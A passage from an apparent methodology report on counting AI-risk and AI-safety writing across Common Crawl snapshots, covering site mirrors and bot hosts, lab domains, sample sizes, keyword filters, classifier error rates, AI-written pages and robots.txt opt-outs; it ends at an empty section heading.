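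Each LessWrong post has an identifier in its address, a string of 17 letters and digits that comes before the title and stays the same if the title changes. Counting each identifier once merges addresses that differ only in their title or tracking codes.

Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong with the same identifier. The two copies are on different domains, so their keys don't match, but merging by identifier counts each shared post once.

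GreaterWrong, an independent site that displays LessWrong and other forums in a different design, adds a third copy. The archive gives a GreaterWrong address for every LessWrong post, and the post about excluding safety research has a copy there. Mirrors can also hide changes in what the crawler is able to fetch from the original. *Keeping content out of AI training datasets*, another LessWrong post, points out that a robots.txt file covers only the host it is on, and that a mirror may not have the same file. If LessWrong blocked Common Crawl's crawler, its posts could still enter the snapshots through GreaterWrong.

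LessWrong's move to new software in 2018 also affects long series, because it changed each post's address from a path under `/lw/` to one under `/posts/`. A search of the new path alone would find almost nothing in snapshots from before 2018. Searching both paths would count older posts twice in the cumulative total, because the old addresses contain a different, shorter identifier. An analyst could match the two addresses by title or, where the archive has it, by the old identifier.

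### The EA Forum's bot host

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is a discussion site for people seeking the most effective ways to do good, and AI risk is one of its main subjects. In May 2023 its developers announced several changes, including a separate site for bots. GreaterWrong hosts a copy of the announcement, *Forum update* (2023).

The EA Forum's developers wrote that programs collecting its posts had long been causing performance problems. One of them added in a comment that, a couple of weeks earlier, bots had been taking the site down for a few minutes almost every day. The new site, forum-bots.effectivealtruism.org, had the same posts and comments but ran on different servers. The developers planned to block bots from the main site shortly after the announcement and redirect them to the new one. In a notice on the new site, the forum still asks anyone who collects pages automatically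 to use that site instead of the main one.

The forum's server checks the user agent, the name a program gives when it requests a page. If the name matches a known bot's, the server redirects the request to the same page on the bot host. This applies to every kind of request, including those for the forum's structured data.

Suppose Common Crawl captured 8,000 pages from the main host before the change. Afterwards it captured 500 there and 8,800 on the bot host. A count of the main host alone would show a 94% fall, even though total captures from the forum had risen by 16%. The apparent fall would come in mid-2023, when public discussion of extinction from AI was growing quickly.

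It is not known whether this happened. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself as CCBot, so the forum's server could easily have recognised it, but the developers did not list the bots they redirected. Nobody appears to have published counts of the forum's captures before and after the change.

The URL index could show whether the forum's developers redirected CCBot to the bot host. When a server redirects the crawler, the index records the status code and, as Thompson's examples show, the destination address. An analyst could look up forum.effectivealtruism.org in the snapshots Common Crawl gathered in March and April 2023 (CC-MAIN-2023-14) and that autumn (CC-MAIN-2023-40). If the developers did redirect CCBot, the later snapshot should contain many redirects to the bot host. The May/June snapshot between them is less useful because the redirect may have begun partway through the crawl.

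Pages from the bot host in a snapshot would not prove a redirect, because the crawler could have reached them through links. Whatever the cause, the two hosts should be counted together. Their keys begin with `org,effectivealtruism,forum)` and `org,effectivealtruism,forum-bots)`. Both copies of a post contain the same identifier, so the analyst can remove repeats as on LessWrong. Otherwise, a post would be counted twice whenever a snapshot contained both copies.

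Some pages on the bot host contain almost no text. The page for EA Forum's *Leverhulme Center for the Future of Intelligence* topic has only a title, a few menu items and a message that the site needs JavaScript. A crawler that doesn't run JavaScript would record this page as a successful capture, just as it would a long essay. Counting only posts excludes topic pages, but the crawler might also receive empty versions of posts. A sudden drop in the stored length of post pages would suggest this.

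### Safety organisations' websites

Research organisations change their web addresses more often than forums do, and many have several at once. Tracking one organisation's pages across snapshots therefore requires a list of every host it has used.

| Organisation | Hosts to include | What a search of one host can miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | openai.com, alignment.openai.com | The alignment research blog, on the second host |
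| Anthropic | anthropic.com, alignment.anthropic.com, transformer-circuits.pub | Alignment posts on the second host and interpretability papers on the third |
| Google DeepMind | deepmind.com, deepmind.google | Pages published after the company moved to the second domain in 2023 |
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | evals.alignment.org, metr.org | Its early work, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center |
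| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | singinst.org, intelligence.org | Work from before 2013, when it was called the Singularity Institute |

For OpenAI, it is enough to search the whole of openai.com, which would find any capture of its post on alignment midtraining. A search of the main host alone would miss that post. Searching one registered domain isn't enough for Anthropic, because transformer-circuits.pub is a separate domain whose name doesn't identify the company.

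New hosts also take time to enter the archive, because few sites link to a research blog in its first months. A subdomain such as alignment.openai.com shares the crawl budget of openai.com, which many sites link to, but a new domain such as metr.org starts with few links and probably a small budget. A lab could therefore publish a steady number of posts each month while its captures rose from almost nothing.

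Moving an existing site distorts page counts in a different way. Common Crawl reorganised its own website in 2023 and left redirects at the old addresses. The Host Index shows a large spike in redirected pages that lasted a couple of months. A lab that moved its blog would probably have a similar spike. Successful captures at the old address would fall, and those at the new address would rise more gradually. Adding the two hosts' counts would not entirely remove the dip, and the cumulative count would include each moved article twice.

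The Host Index helps find these moves. If successful captures from a lab's old host fall while redirects rise suddenly, this suggests that the lab has moved its pages to a new host. If redirects stay flat and missing pages rise instead, the lab may have deleted the pages or moved them without redirects.

Safety organisations also publish on sites they don't own. DeepMind's safety team has posted on Medium and the Alignment Forum, and researchers at several organisations write on Substack. To include these blogs in an index search, the analyst has to list each one, because searching all of Medium or Substack would bring in millions of unrelated pages. On a shared forum, a post's URL does not show which organisation the author works for.

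### Published counts

Nobody appears to have published how many pages any Common Crawl snapshot holds from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum or an AI safety organisation. Common Crawl charts the new URLs in each snapshot and the distinct URLs across several snapshots combined, but these are totals for the whole archive.

The nearest published figures by site are for C4, a filtered corpus that Google made from the April 2019 snapshot. In April 2023 the Washington Post released a tool that shows each site's token count and rank in C4. Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, looked up his own blog and found 189,767 tokens, ranking it 106,649th with 0.0001% of the total. Nobody appears to have published these figures for LessWrong or the other forums, although anyone could have looked them up with the tool.

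The tool counts each host separately. This didn't affect the figure for Willison's blog, which has a single host, but it can undercount larger publishers that use several. LawNext's *What makes LLM based AI so smart* (2023) listed the tokens from well-known legal sites. After publication, someone pointed out that several entries belonged to one publisher, Justia. Together they came to 92 million tokens, which appeared to make Justia the fifth-largest source in the corpus. The same undercount is possible for an AI company whose safety blog has its own host.

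C4 comes from a single snapshot, taken more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so a figure from it couldn't show growth. The figure would also reflect Google's filters. As Paris and colleagues note, filtering can't bring back a page the crawler never fetched. If a forum had few tokens in C4, the analyst would need to check the April 2019 URL index to learn whether the crawler had missed its pages or Google had removed them.

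Other public discussion is about whether the forums are in training data. In the LessWrong thread *Are LLMs being trained using LessWrong text*, one person reported that Claude knew details of their posts without searching the web, and another reported that models could imitate how particular members comment. Neither gave a page count. A third noted that Claude's general awareness of LessWrong could come from other sites that mention it.

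## Counting AI-risk text by subject in each snapshot

A count by site misses AI-risk text on sites outside the analyst's list, including most newspaper articles and personal blogs. To find those pages, the analyst has to search their text. No published study appears to do this for AI risk across several snapshots, but researchers have tried most of the steps on other questions.

### Pew's 49 samples

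*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, has the closest design, but it tracks text written by AI rather than text about it. The team drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of the 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. They ran each page's text through Open Pangram, a detection model that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted scores of 0.2 or more as signs of AI authorship.

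In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed such signs. Among pages in that sample dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% did. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, 10% to 15% of the pages in a typical sample give a publication date in their code.

The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI-written text. Pew concluded that most of these were false positives after running 62,370 of its pages through a more accurate commercial model, which found very little AI text in the early snapshots.

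An analyst could copy this design for AI risk by replacing the authorship detector with one for subject. Checking for false alarms would be harder, because people were already writing about AI risk when Common Crawl began, so no early snapshot has a true count of zero to compare with.

### Old and new pages in one snapshot

The 10% figure measures the stock of pages, since it covers everything the crawler fetched in July 2026, including many pages written before ChatGPT existed. The 35% figure leaves out those older pages, so it is closer to a measure of the flow of new ones.

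Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how old a snapshot's pages are. Suppose that 35% of all the post-ChatGPT pages show signs of AI authorship, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the older ones. If x is the share of pages from after ChatGPT's release, then

0.35x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.10

and x is about 0.26. On these assumptions, nearly three quarters of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot were more than three and a half years old. The estimate is loose because, as Pew points out, pages that give a date are not a random selection.

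All these old pages would make a rise in AI-risk writing look much smaller. Suppose that 500 in every million pages from before ChatGPT's release discuss AI risk, and 2,000 in every million since. The July 2026 snapshot would have 0.74 × 500 + 0.26 × 2,000 = 890 AI-risk pages per million. AI risk's share of the snapshot would have risen by only 78%, even though its share of new writing had quadrupled.

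To measure the flow, the analyst needs to know when each page was written. The crawl date can be years too late, as with the old Wikipedia articles in RedPajama. *Dated Data* found that a model trained on that corpus best predicted the mid-2019 versions of the articles.

Some servers send a last-modified time with a page, which is another possible source of dates. Thompson collected these times from a sample of 69 million pages in the September/October 2023 snapshot. About 12 million pages, or 17%, had one. Over 10 million of the dates fell in 2023, and 1.3 million fell in earlier years.

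Most of the recent dates don't show how old the text is. Thompson compared them with the crawl time for pages fetched on two days in September. The two times matched to the second in 53% of cases and were within three seconds in 70%. The servers had evidently built those pages when the crawler requested them. An essay from 2012 on such a server would have a date in September 2023, so an analyst should discard any date close to the crawl time.

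The older dates look more reliable. Thompson counted pages by year in the 2019 and 2023 snapshots and got very similar curves, although the snapshots shared less than 0.4% of their pages. An analyst could therefore search a single recent snapshot for AI-risk text and sort the results by year.

This method misses deleted pages, and it misses more of them from earlier years. In the simple model that Paris and colleagues fitted to German university sites, 73% of addresses survived each year. At that rate, about 4% of the pages from ten years ago would still be online. A subject with the same number of new pages every year would appear to have grown 23-fold over the decade.

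Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, avoided much of this problem by sampling pages by the month the Internet Archive, a separate web archive, first saved them. They drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025 and read the oldest saved copy of each page. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites contained text AI had written or helped write.

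Pew notes that this matches its own 35%, but the two figures cover different periods. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for sites that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers more than three years of pages, including those from 2023, when AI-written text was much rarer.

Sampling by first capture would also work for AI-risk text in Common Crawl, with two changes. The crawler often finds pages years after their publication, so the analyst would need to remove pages with an older date in their text or code. Dolezal and colleagues also judged each page by its longest paragraph, which is reasonable for detecting an author's style. But the longest paragraph of an essay on AI risk may not mention AI, so a subject count should use the whole text.

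### How many pages a sample needs

Pew's samples are large enough to track something that appears on one page in ten, but AI-risk text is probably much rarer. If it makes up 0.1% of pages, a sample of 10,000 contains about 10 AI-risk pages, with a standard deviation of about 3, the square root of 10. One snapshot could easily yield 7 and the next 13 even if the true share stayed the same.

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the sample size needed to detect a change. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), each snapshot needs

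n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

pages, where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares in the two snapshots. For a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, this is 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500. Smaller changes and rarer subjects need far more.

| Share in the first snapshot | Change to detect | Pages needed from each snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Doubling | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | Doubling | 23,500 |
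| 0.1% | Rise of a fifth | 430,000 |
| 0.01% | Doubling | 235,000 |

Pew's data could still show a trend if the snapshots were combined by year. The 49 samples span about five and a half years, which gives almost 90,000 pages a year. If 0.1% of those pages were about AI risk, there would be about 90 a year, give or take 9 or 10. That would be enough to clearly show a doubling from one year to the next, but not a rise of a fifth.

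### Using one hundredth of a snapshot

Common Crawl divides each snapshot into 100 segments, which makes much larger samples practical. If one segment resembles the whole snapshot, an analyst can read only that 1% of the text. For August 2026, that is about 60 gibibytes of compressed text instead of 5.84 tebibytes.

Thompson tested the idea on four snapshots from 2019 to 2023, using information in the index. He ranked the 100 most common file types in each whole snapshot by frequency, then compared that ranking with the one in each segment. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The correlations ranged from 0.853 to 0.965 and averaged about 0.93.

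Some segments represent the whole snapshot better than others, so Thompson looked for a way to choose them in advance. The best guide was their mix of languages. In the 2019 snapshot, the two segments whose language mix was closest to that of the whole ranked at about the 75th percentile of all segments for how well they matched its last-modified dates. Choosing by language is therefore better than choosing at random, though not by a wide margin.

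The rank correlations give little direct evidence about a rare subject, because a segment could have file types in the right order and still have too many AI-risk pages. Sampling error would be small, since one segment of the August 2026 snapshot has about 21 million pages, and a subject with a 0.1% share would have about 21,000 pages in it, give or take 150. But much AI-risk text is on a few forums, and if Common Crawl had put an unusually large part of one forum into a single segment, that segment would overstate the share of AI-risk text in the snapshot.

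An analyst can easily check in the index whether a site's captures are spread evenly across segments, because the file location in each row includes the segment number. If a snapshot had 10,000 captures from LessWrong and Common Crawl had assigned them to segments at random, each segment would have about 100, give or take 10. An analyst who found 400 in one segment should use a different segment, or draw pages at random from the whole index as Pew did.

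### FineWeb's snapshot labels

FineWeb already contains cleaned English text from a long series of snapshots, so an analyst could skip the extraction step. According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, each document has a "dump" field that gives its snapshot, such as CC-MAIN-2021-43. The "date" field gives the time the page was crawled, not when it was written.

*The FineWeb Datasets* explains why the developers removed near-copies only within each snapshot. They first tried removing them across all 96 snapshots, from newest to oldest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, because a page crawled in both 2013 and 2023 survived only in the 2023 snapshot. Models trained on the remaining text performed poorly, so the developers abandoned the approach. This approach would also have made old essays look recent, as the Olmo 3 method does.

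Within a snapshot, the developers compared documents by their five-word sequences. If two documents share a fraction s of these sequences, the chance that the method treats them as copies is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 77% for a similarity of 0.75 and nearly 99% for 0.85. The method keeps one document from each group of copies, chosen at random. A post that appears on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong would therefore usually survive once per snapshot, on any of the three sites. This suits a count by subject but makes FineWeb unreliable for a count by site.

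When the developers tried keeping only one document per address across all snapshots, they lost 71.5% of the tokens. To measure the stock, an analyst should keep these repeats and calculate a share for each snapshot. To measure the flow, the analyst should keep only the earliest capture of each address, then look for evidence of the page's real age.

FineWeb's filters can also affect a share. Hugging Face's *fineweb* page lists the number of documents for each snapshot, which readers can compare with Thompson's counts of captures.

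| Snapshot | Captures | FineWeb documents | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 2,955 million | 239 million | 8.1% |
| July/August 2021 | 3,165 million | 304 million | 9.6% |
| September/October 2023 | 3,445 million | 327 million | 9.5% |

Suppose that in both 2019 and 2021 the filters kept 30% of AI-risk pages, most of which are long English prose, and AI-risk text made up the same share of captures. Its share of FineWeb would still fall by 16%, only because more pages on other subjects passed the filters in 2021.

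The later subsets are smaller. The December 2024 snapshot has 179 million documents, 45% fewer than the September/October 2023 snapshot, so raw counts of AI-risk documents would be misleading here too. But 179 million documents are still far more than the sample-size formula requires, and searching all of them is feasible. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed junk text to AI crawlers, searched two whole FineWeb snapshots, more than 443 million documents, for such text. It also reports that FineWeb now extends to June 2025, so it includes the months just after *AI 2027* appeared.

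### A keyword filter for text about AI

The next requirement is a way to recognise AI-risk text. The filter that Tice and colleagues used to remove AI text from a model's training data is the nearest thing to a ready-made detector. It searches the full text of each document for terms from nine lists and ignores capital letters. Terms from four of the lists are enough to flag a document on their own:

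- 32 names of fictional machines that turn on people, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet
- 29 AI safety organisations, such as MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Redwood Research
- 9 AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic
- 151 general AI terms, such as "LLM" and "transformer"

The other five lists work in two stages. A document must contain one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a term from one of the remaining four lists. These contain negative verbs like "manipulates", negative adjectives like "dangerous", terms for existential risk like "extinction", and a few nouns, including "consciousness" and "goals".

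The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Neither number estimates the amount of AI-risk text, because Tice and colleagues wanted a corpus with almost no discussion of AI and accepted many false positives to get it. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. Flagged documents also covered software, ecology, the military and government. The filter's rules would even match a report on a robot football tournament, because it mentions both robots and goals.

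Three flagged documents reproduced in the paper show how broad the category is. The first is a news story about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the military's use of AI. The second is a podcast transcript that goes from an advertisement for a networking course to speculation about war with another intelligent species. The third is an article on types of AI that ethical developers should avoid. A human reader might say all three discuss AI or conflict with nonhuman minds, but none clearly meets the definition of AI-risk text.

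If the filter flagged 9.30% of pages, and AI-risk text made up 0.1% of pages and was all caught, about one flagged page in 93 would be about AI risk. The real ratio is unknown. The 9.30% figure also seems to be a share of tokens rather than pages, because 453.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens remained after filtering. Long pages have more chances to include a listed term, so the filter probably flagged less than 9.30% of pages.

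Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand to develop the filter. Of these, 230 described conflict between people and AI or other nonhuman minds, and the team aimed to flag all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because they designed the filter's list around these documents, the test can't show how many similar pages the filter would miss elsewhere.

The 9.30% is also a single figure for all crawling from 2013 to 2022. The unfiltered pool from which Li and colleagues built the corpus has the same file structure as Common Crawl's raw archive, with one output file for each original file. Anyone could therefore run the filter on each snapshot separately and get a series for those years.

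The flagged share would be a poor measure of discussion of AI risk after 2022 because the filter matches every page that mentions OpenAI, including recipes that credit ChatGPT and advice on using it to write a cover letter. A jump in the share would mainly reflect ChatGPT's popularity.

The filter would be more useful as a first step, before a more careful classifier. With the same hypothetical 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 pages would have 10 AI-risk pages, while 10,000 flagged pages would have about 108. Detecting a doubling would take about 2,200 flagged pages from each snapshot, provided that the flagged share of all pages didn't change much. If it did, the analyst would have to multiply each snapshot's flagged share by the AI-risk share among its flagged pages.

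### Errors in sorting pages by subject

A language model could do the careful classification. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used one to classify documents sampled from training corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In random samples of 100,000 and then 200,000 documents from Dolma, a corpus made largely of web pages, the left-leaning share was 4.1% and then 4.3%, and the right-leaning share was 1.5% and then 1.6%. This suggests that 100,000 pages are enough for subjects that make up a few per cent of a corpus. A subject with a share of 0.1% would have only about 100 pages in a sample of that size, and the count would have a random error of about 10%.

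To choose a classifier, Ceron and colleagues compared several models on 900 news articles that experts had labelled. The best model mislabelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left-leaning. At that rate, it would have labelled about 14% of Dolma left-leaning even if the corpus contained no left-leaning pages. It labelled only about 4% left-leaning, so its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower than on news articles. An analyst counting AI-risk text should therefore measure false alarms on random web pages from each period, since a test set of essays about AI would give the wrong rate.

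Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the measured share and growth of a rare subject. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of AI-risk pages and wrongly flags one in every thousand other pages. If the true share is 0.1%, the measured share is about 0.19%, and more than half the pages it flags are mistakes. If the true share then doubles, the measured share rises to 0.28%, an increase of only 47%.

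An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

where r is the fraction of AI-risk pages that the classifier finds and f is the fraction of other pages that it wrongly flags. Estimating f is laborious, because someone has to read about 10,000 unrelated pages to find 10 false alarms.

Running the keyword filter first reduces the problem because the classifier is never run on the roughly 90% of pages that don't mention AI. If its error rate on flagged pages were still one in a thousand, the measured share would be about 0.10% before the doubling and 0.19% after it, close to the true shares. The error rate would probably be higher, since flagged pages look more like AI-risk text than recipes or shop listings do.

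### Words that change meaning

Error rates also change over time because word usage changes. On most of the web, "alignment" refers to car wheels, teeth, text on a page or political loyalty. In machine translation research, it means matching words or pages with their translations, as in the name of CCAligned, a 2019 collection of translated pages. Only a small group of specialists once used the word in its AI safety sense, but that sense has become common since companies began using it for the training of chatbots.

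Requiring a second term such as "language model" doesn't exclude every unrelated use of "alignment". A 2025 paper by Ceron and colleagues on political bias in language models repeatedly uses the word, both for the match between a model's training data and its behaviour and for the politics of a news article.

A raw count of the word "alignment" could hide very rapid growth in its AI sense. Suppose that 500 pages per million contained the word in 2014, 2% of them in the AI sense, and that 600 per million contained it in 2025, 25% of them in the AI sense. Pages containing the word would have increased by a fifth, while pages using it in the AI sense would have increased from 10 to 150 per million.

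The term "LLM" could cause the opposite error, making the later growth look smaller than it was. In old snapshots it usually stands for a master's degree in law, so a filter with this term would flag law schools' websites in 2013 and pages about chatbots in 2024. "MIRI" and "transformer" are also unreliable on their own. Because the filter ignores capital letters, "MIRI" matches the Malaysian city of Miri as well as an instrument on the James Webb telescope. "Transformer" matches pages about electrical equipment.

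Even when "AI safety" has its intended meaning, the work it covers has changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted research papers on AI safety by topic and year. Between 2020 and 2025, the share on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The share on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

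The 2020 figures are probably based on few papers. The study marks years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable, and 55.9% and 17.6% match 19 and 6 papers out of 34. But the direction of change fits safety research's shift towards testing and restricting chatbots.

The vocabulary of AI risk changes over time, so a keyword list from 2015 would miss much of the later writing, and one from 2025 would miss many early pages. Names change too, so a search for "MIRI" alone would miss pages from when it was called the Singularity Institute. The safest approach is to collect terms from several periods, then have people read a sample of the matching pages from each year and record how many are about AI risk.

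A written definition of the subject helps keep the counts consistent across snapshots. If someone working in 2026 counts a paper on stopping chatbots from giving medical advice as AI safety, they should apply the same rule to a paper from 2016. Otherwise the count would mix growth in the field with changes in how broadly people use the term "AI safety".

### Pages written by AI

AI-written text adds to later counts by increasing the number of pages on every popular subject and by changing how often certain words appear.

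The change in vocabulary affects searches for "alignment". Pew tracked 27 words and phrases that AI models favour, such as "delve", "pivotal" and "align with". Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, their combined frequency rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 26.0 in the first half of 2026. Pew doesn't give a separate figure for "align with", but a search for every word beginning with "align" would include it, and the count would probably rise even if writing about AI risk did not increase.

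AI-written pages are not spread evenly across the web.

| Period | .com pages with signs of AI | .org pages | .edu pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

Discussion of AI risk appears on all three kinds of site. The AI-written share of pages on the subject could be well above or below the web average, and there seems to be no published measurement of it.

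AI-written pages could have a large effect on a trend. Suppose that 1,000 new AI-risk pages appeared in a month in 2022, all written by people, and 3,000 in a month in 2026. If 35% of the later pages were AI-written, people wrote 1,950 of them. The total would have tripled, while the number written by people would have slightly less than doubled.

Whether to include AI-written pages depends on the reason for counting. A count meant to track public concern should separate them out, because a company can generate a hundred articles on the dangers of AI to attract visitors from search engines. They should be included in a count of what future models will read, since the documents that changed models' behaviour most in Tice and colleagues' experiments were machine-written.

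Separating human from AI writing about AI risk requires an authorship label and a subject label for each page. *IdeaLens* (2026), a project to detect AI-generated ideas in long texts, drew on WildAI, a release of FineWeb pages already labeled by topic, format and authorship. An analyst could add an AI-risk label to such pages and compare the two groups.

The million documents that IdeaLens selected from that release can't show how common AI-written text is. The project kept only pages of at least 500 words that the detector judged entirely human or entirely AI, in eight long formats such as news articles and personal blogs. AI wrote 56% of its training documents, more than five times Pew's figure for the web in July 2026.

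## Opt-outs in robots.txt and blocks by servers

Since 2023 many site owners have closed their sites to Common Crawl, news publishers far more often than most. Some owners use the site's robots.txt file to ask the crawler to stay away. Other sites' servers refuse its requests, sometimes because of a hosting company's settings. Either can lower the count of AI-risk text in a snapshot even when people are writing as much of it as before.

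### How a robots.txt rule works

Each host has its own robots.txt file, which lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site they should not fetch. Common Crawl gives site owners this rule for keeping out its crawler, CCBot:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

A lone slash in a robots.txt rule stands for every page on the host. A crawler follows the rules under its own name. If the file doesn't name it, the crawler follows the general rules, which have an asterisk in place of a name.

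A site's robots.txt rule that names only GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, has no effect on CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The site's pages keep entering Common Crawl's snapshots, which OpenAI or anyone else can download.

| What the file contains | Effect on later snapshots |
|---|---|
| A ban on GPTBot only | None |
| A ban on CCBot | The site's pages disappear |
| A ban on all crawlers, with exceptions for search engines | The site's pages disappear, although the file never mentions CCBot |
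| A ban on CCBot for comment links only | Comment links disappear and posts stay |

LessWrong has far more comments than posts, so the last rule could remove most of its pages from a snapshot without removing any posts.

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but CCBot obeys it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) put robots.txt rules on their own sites to test which AI crawlers followed them, and found that CCBot did. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl also said that CCBot follows robots.txt in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (Nayak, 2025), and added that publishers can also have their sites excluded by sending a legal letter.

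A ban doesn't remove pages that the crawler fetched earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that scores highest for educational quality. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that barred CCBot from those same pages by August 2025. When a forum adds a ban, its count in later snapshots drops to zero, but its cumulative count stays the same.

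Other ways of opting out have little effect on page counts. One is a "noai" tag in a page's code, which a crawler can read only after fetching the page. Liu and colleagues found the tag on just 17 of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2024. Many sites also forbid crawling in their terms of service, but most crawlers don't take those terms into account.

### Reading a site's past rules

Common Crawl has saved the robots.txt files from each crawl since 2016. Its crawler, CCBot, fetches this file to check which pages it may visit, so the archive holds a dated copy even when a site bans CCBot. An analyst can compare the files from successive snapshots to find when a site added a ban, to within a month or two in recent years.

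In the last crawl of 2023, CCBot requested robots.txt from 74.3 million hosts and received a valid file from 41.6 million, or 56%, according to PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives*.

PADAS Lab also measured the share of rules naming CCBot that banned it from the whole site. Its eight tables, which appear to run from 2016 to 2023, put that share at 20% in the first, 62% in the seventh and 99% in the eighth. This suggests that before 2023 many owners who mentioned CCBot only wanted to keep it out of some directories, and that almost all have since wanted to keep it out altogether. The tables don't give the number of sites with such a rule, so they can't show how much of the web banned CCBot.

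### How many sites closed, and when

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) used Internet Archive copies to reconstruct the rules of about 14,000 domains for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. One sample contained the roughly 4,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training corpora built on Common Crawl, and another contained 10,000 random domains from the same corpora. The team measured closures by tokens, so a large newspaper counted for more than a small blog.

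In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from domains that fully banned at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the figure was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The increase was fastest among news sites, from 3% of their tokens to nearly 45%.

Those totals overstate the loss to Common Crawl because they include sites that banned any one of several organisations. Among the largest domains in C4, bans on OpenAI covered 25.9% of the tokens and bans on Common Crawl covered 13.3%.

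Liu and colleagues read robots.txt rules from Common Crawl's archive. They took the sites that ranked among the 100,000 most popular in every month from October 2022 to October 2024, then kept the 40,455 that had a robots.txt file in all 15 snapshots from that period. Because the set of sites stays the same, changes in the list of popular sites can't affect the trend.

Few of these sites banned any AI crawler before autumn 2023. Bans then rose sharply, and by the end of the period 12% to 14% of the very largest sites fully banned at least one, compared with 8% to 10% of the others. GPTBot and CCBot were the most frequent targets. Bans rose again after August 2024, around the time the European Union's AI Act came into force.

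Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites dropped their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast, which publishes Wired and The New Yorker. Dropping a GPTBot rule doesn't reopen a site to CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Le Monde, The Washington Post and other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while banning other AI crawlers. A count of GPTBot rules would miss any such newspapers that block CCBot.

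Publishers may also lift their blocks to regain lost visits. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) reports that blocking AI crawlers reduced visits to large publishers' sites, including visits by people. If several large publishers lifted their bans on CCBot in the same month, their articles on AI risk would return to the snapshots together and look like a burst of new writing.

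*Is Misinformation More Open* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) has the most detailed series for news. It covers 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, selected using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which judges the accuracy and bias of news outlets. The team read Internet Archive copies of each site's robots.txt file from six dates. The table shows the share of sites that banned each crawler completely.

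| Date | Reputable sites banning CCBot | Reputable sites banning GPTBot | Misinformation sites banning CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 45.1% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 52.8% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 52.0% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 52.5% | 3.1% |

Well over half of the increase in CCBot bans came between September 2023 and January 2024. During the same period, Common Crawl fixed the fault that had excluded co.uk, com.au and 21 other suffixes. British and Australian newspapers could therefore return in the November/December 2023 snapshot while many news sites were banning CCBot. A count of news pages about AI risk could look steady across that snapshot even if the newspapers it covered changed a great deal.

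Sites that block crawlers also differ in quality and politics from those that don't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt rules of 3,668 news outlets in 2025 and found that 55% of those with high ratings for factual reporting banned GPTBot, compared with 4% of those with low ratings. The ban was more common among neutral outlets (58%) than left-leaning (20%) or right-leaning ones (4%).

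They also compared two releases of the FineWeb training dataset and found that the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. The fall is consistent with sites blocking AI crawlers, but two releases can't show whether it began before any site did so. They make no claim about the cause.

### The newest counts

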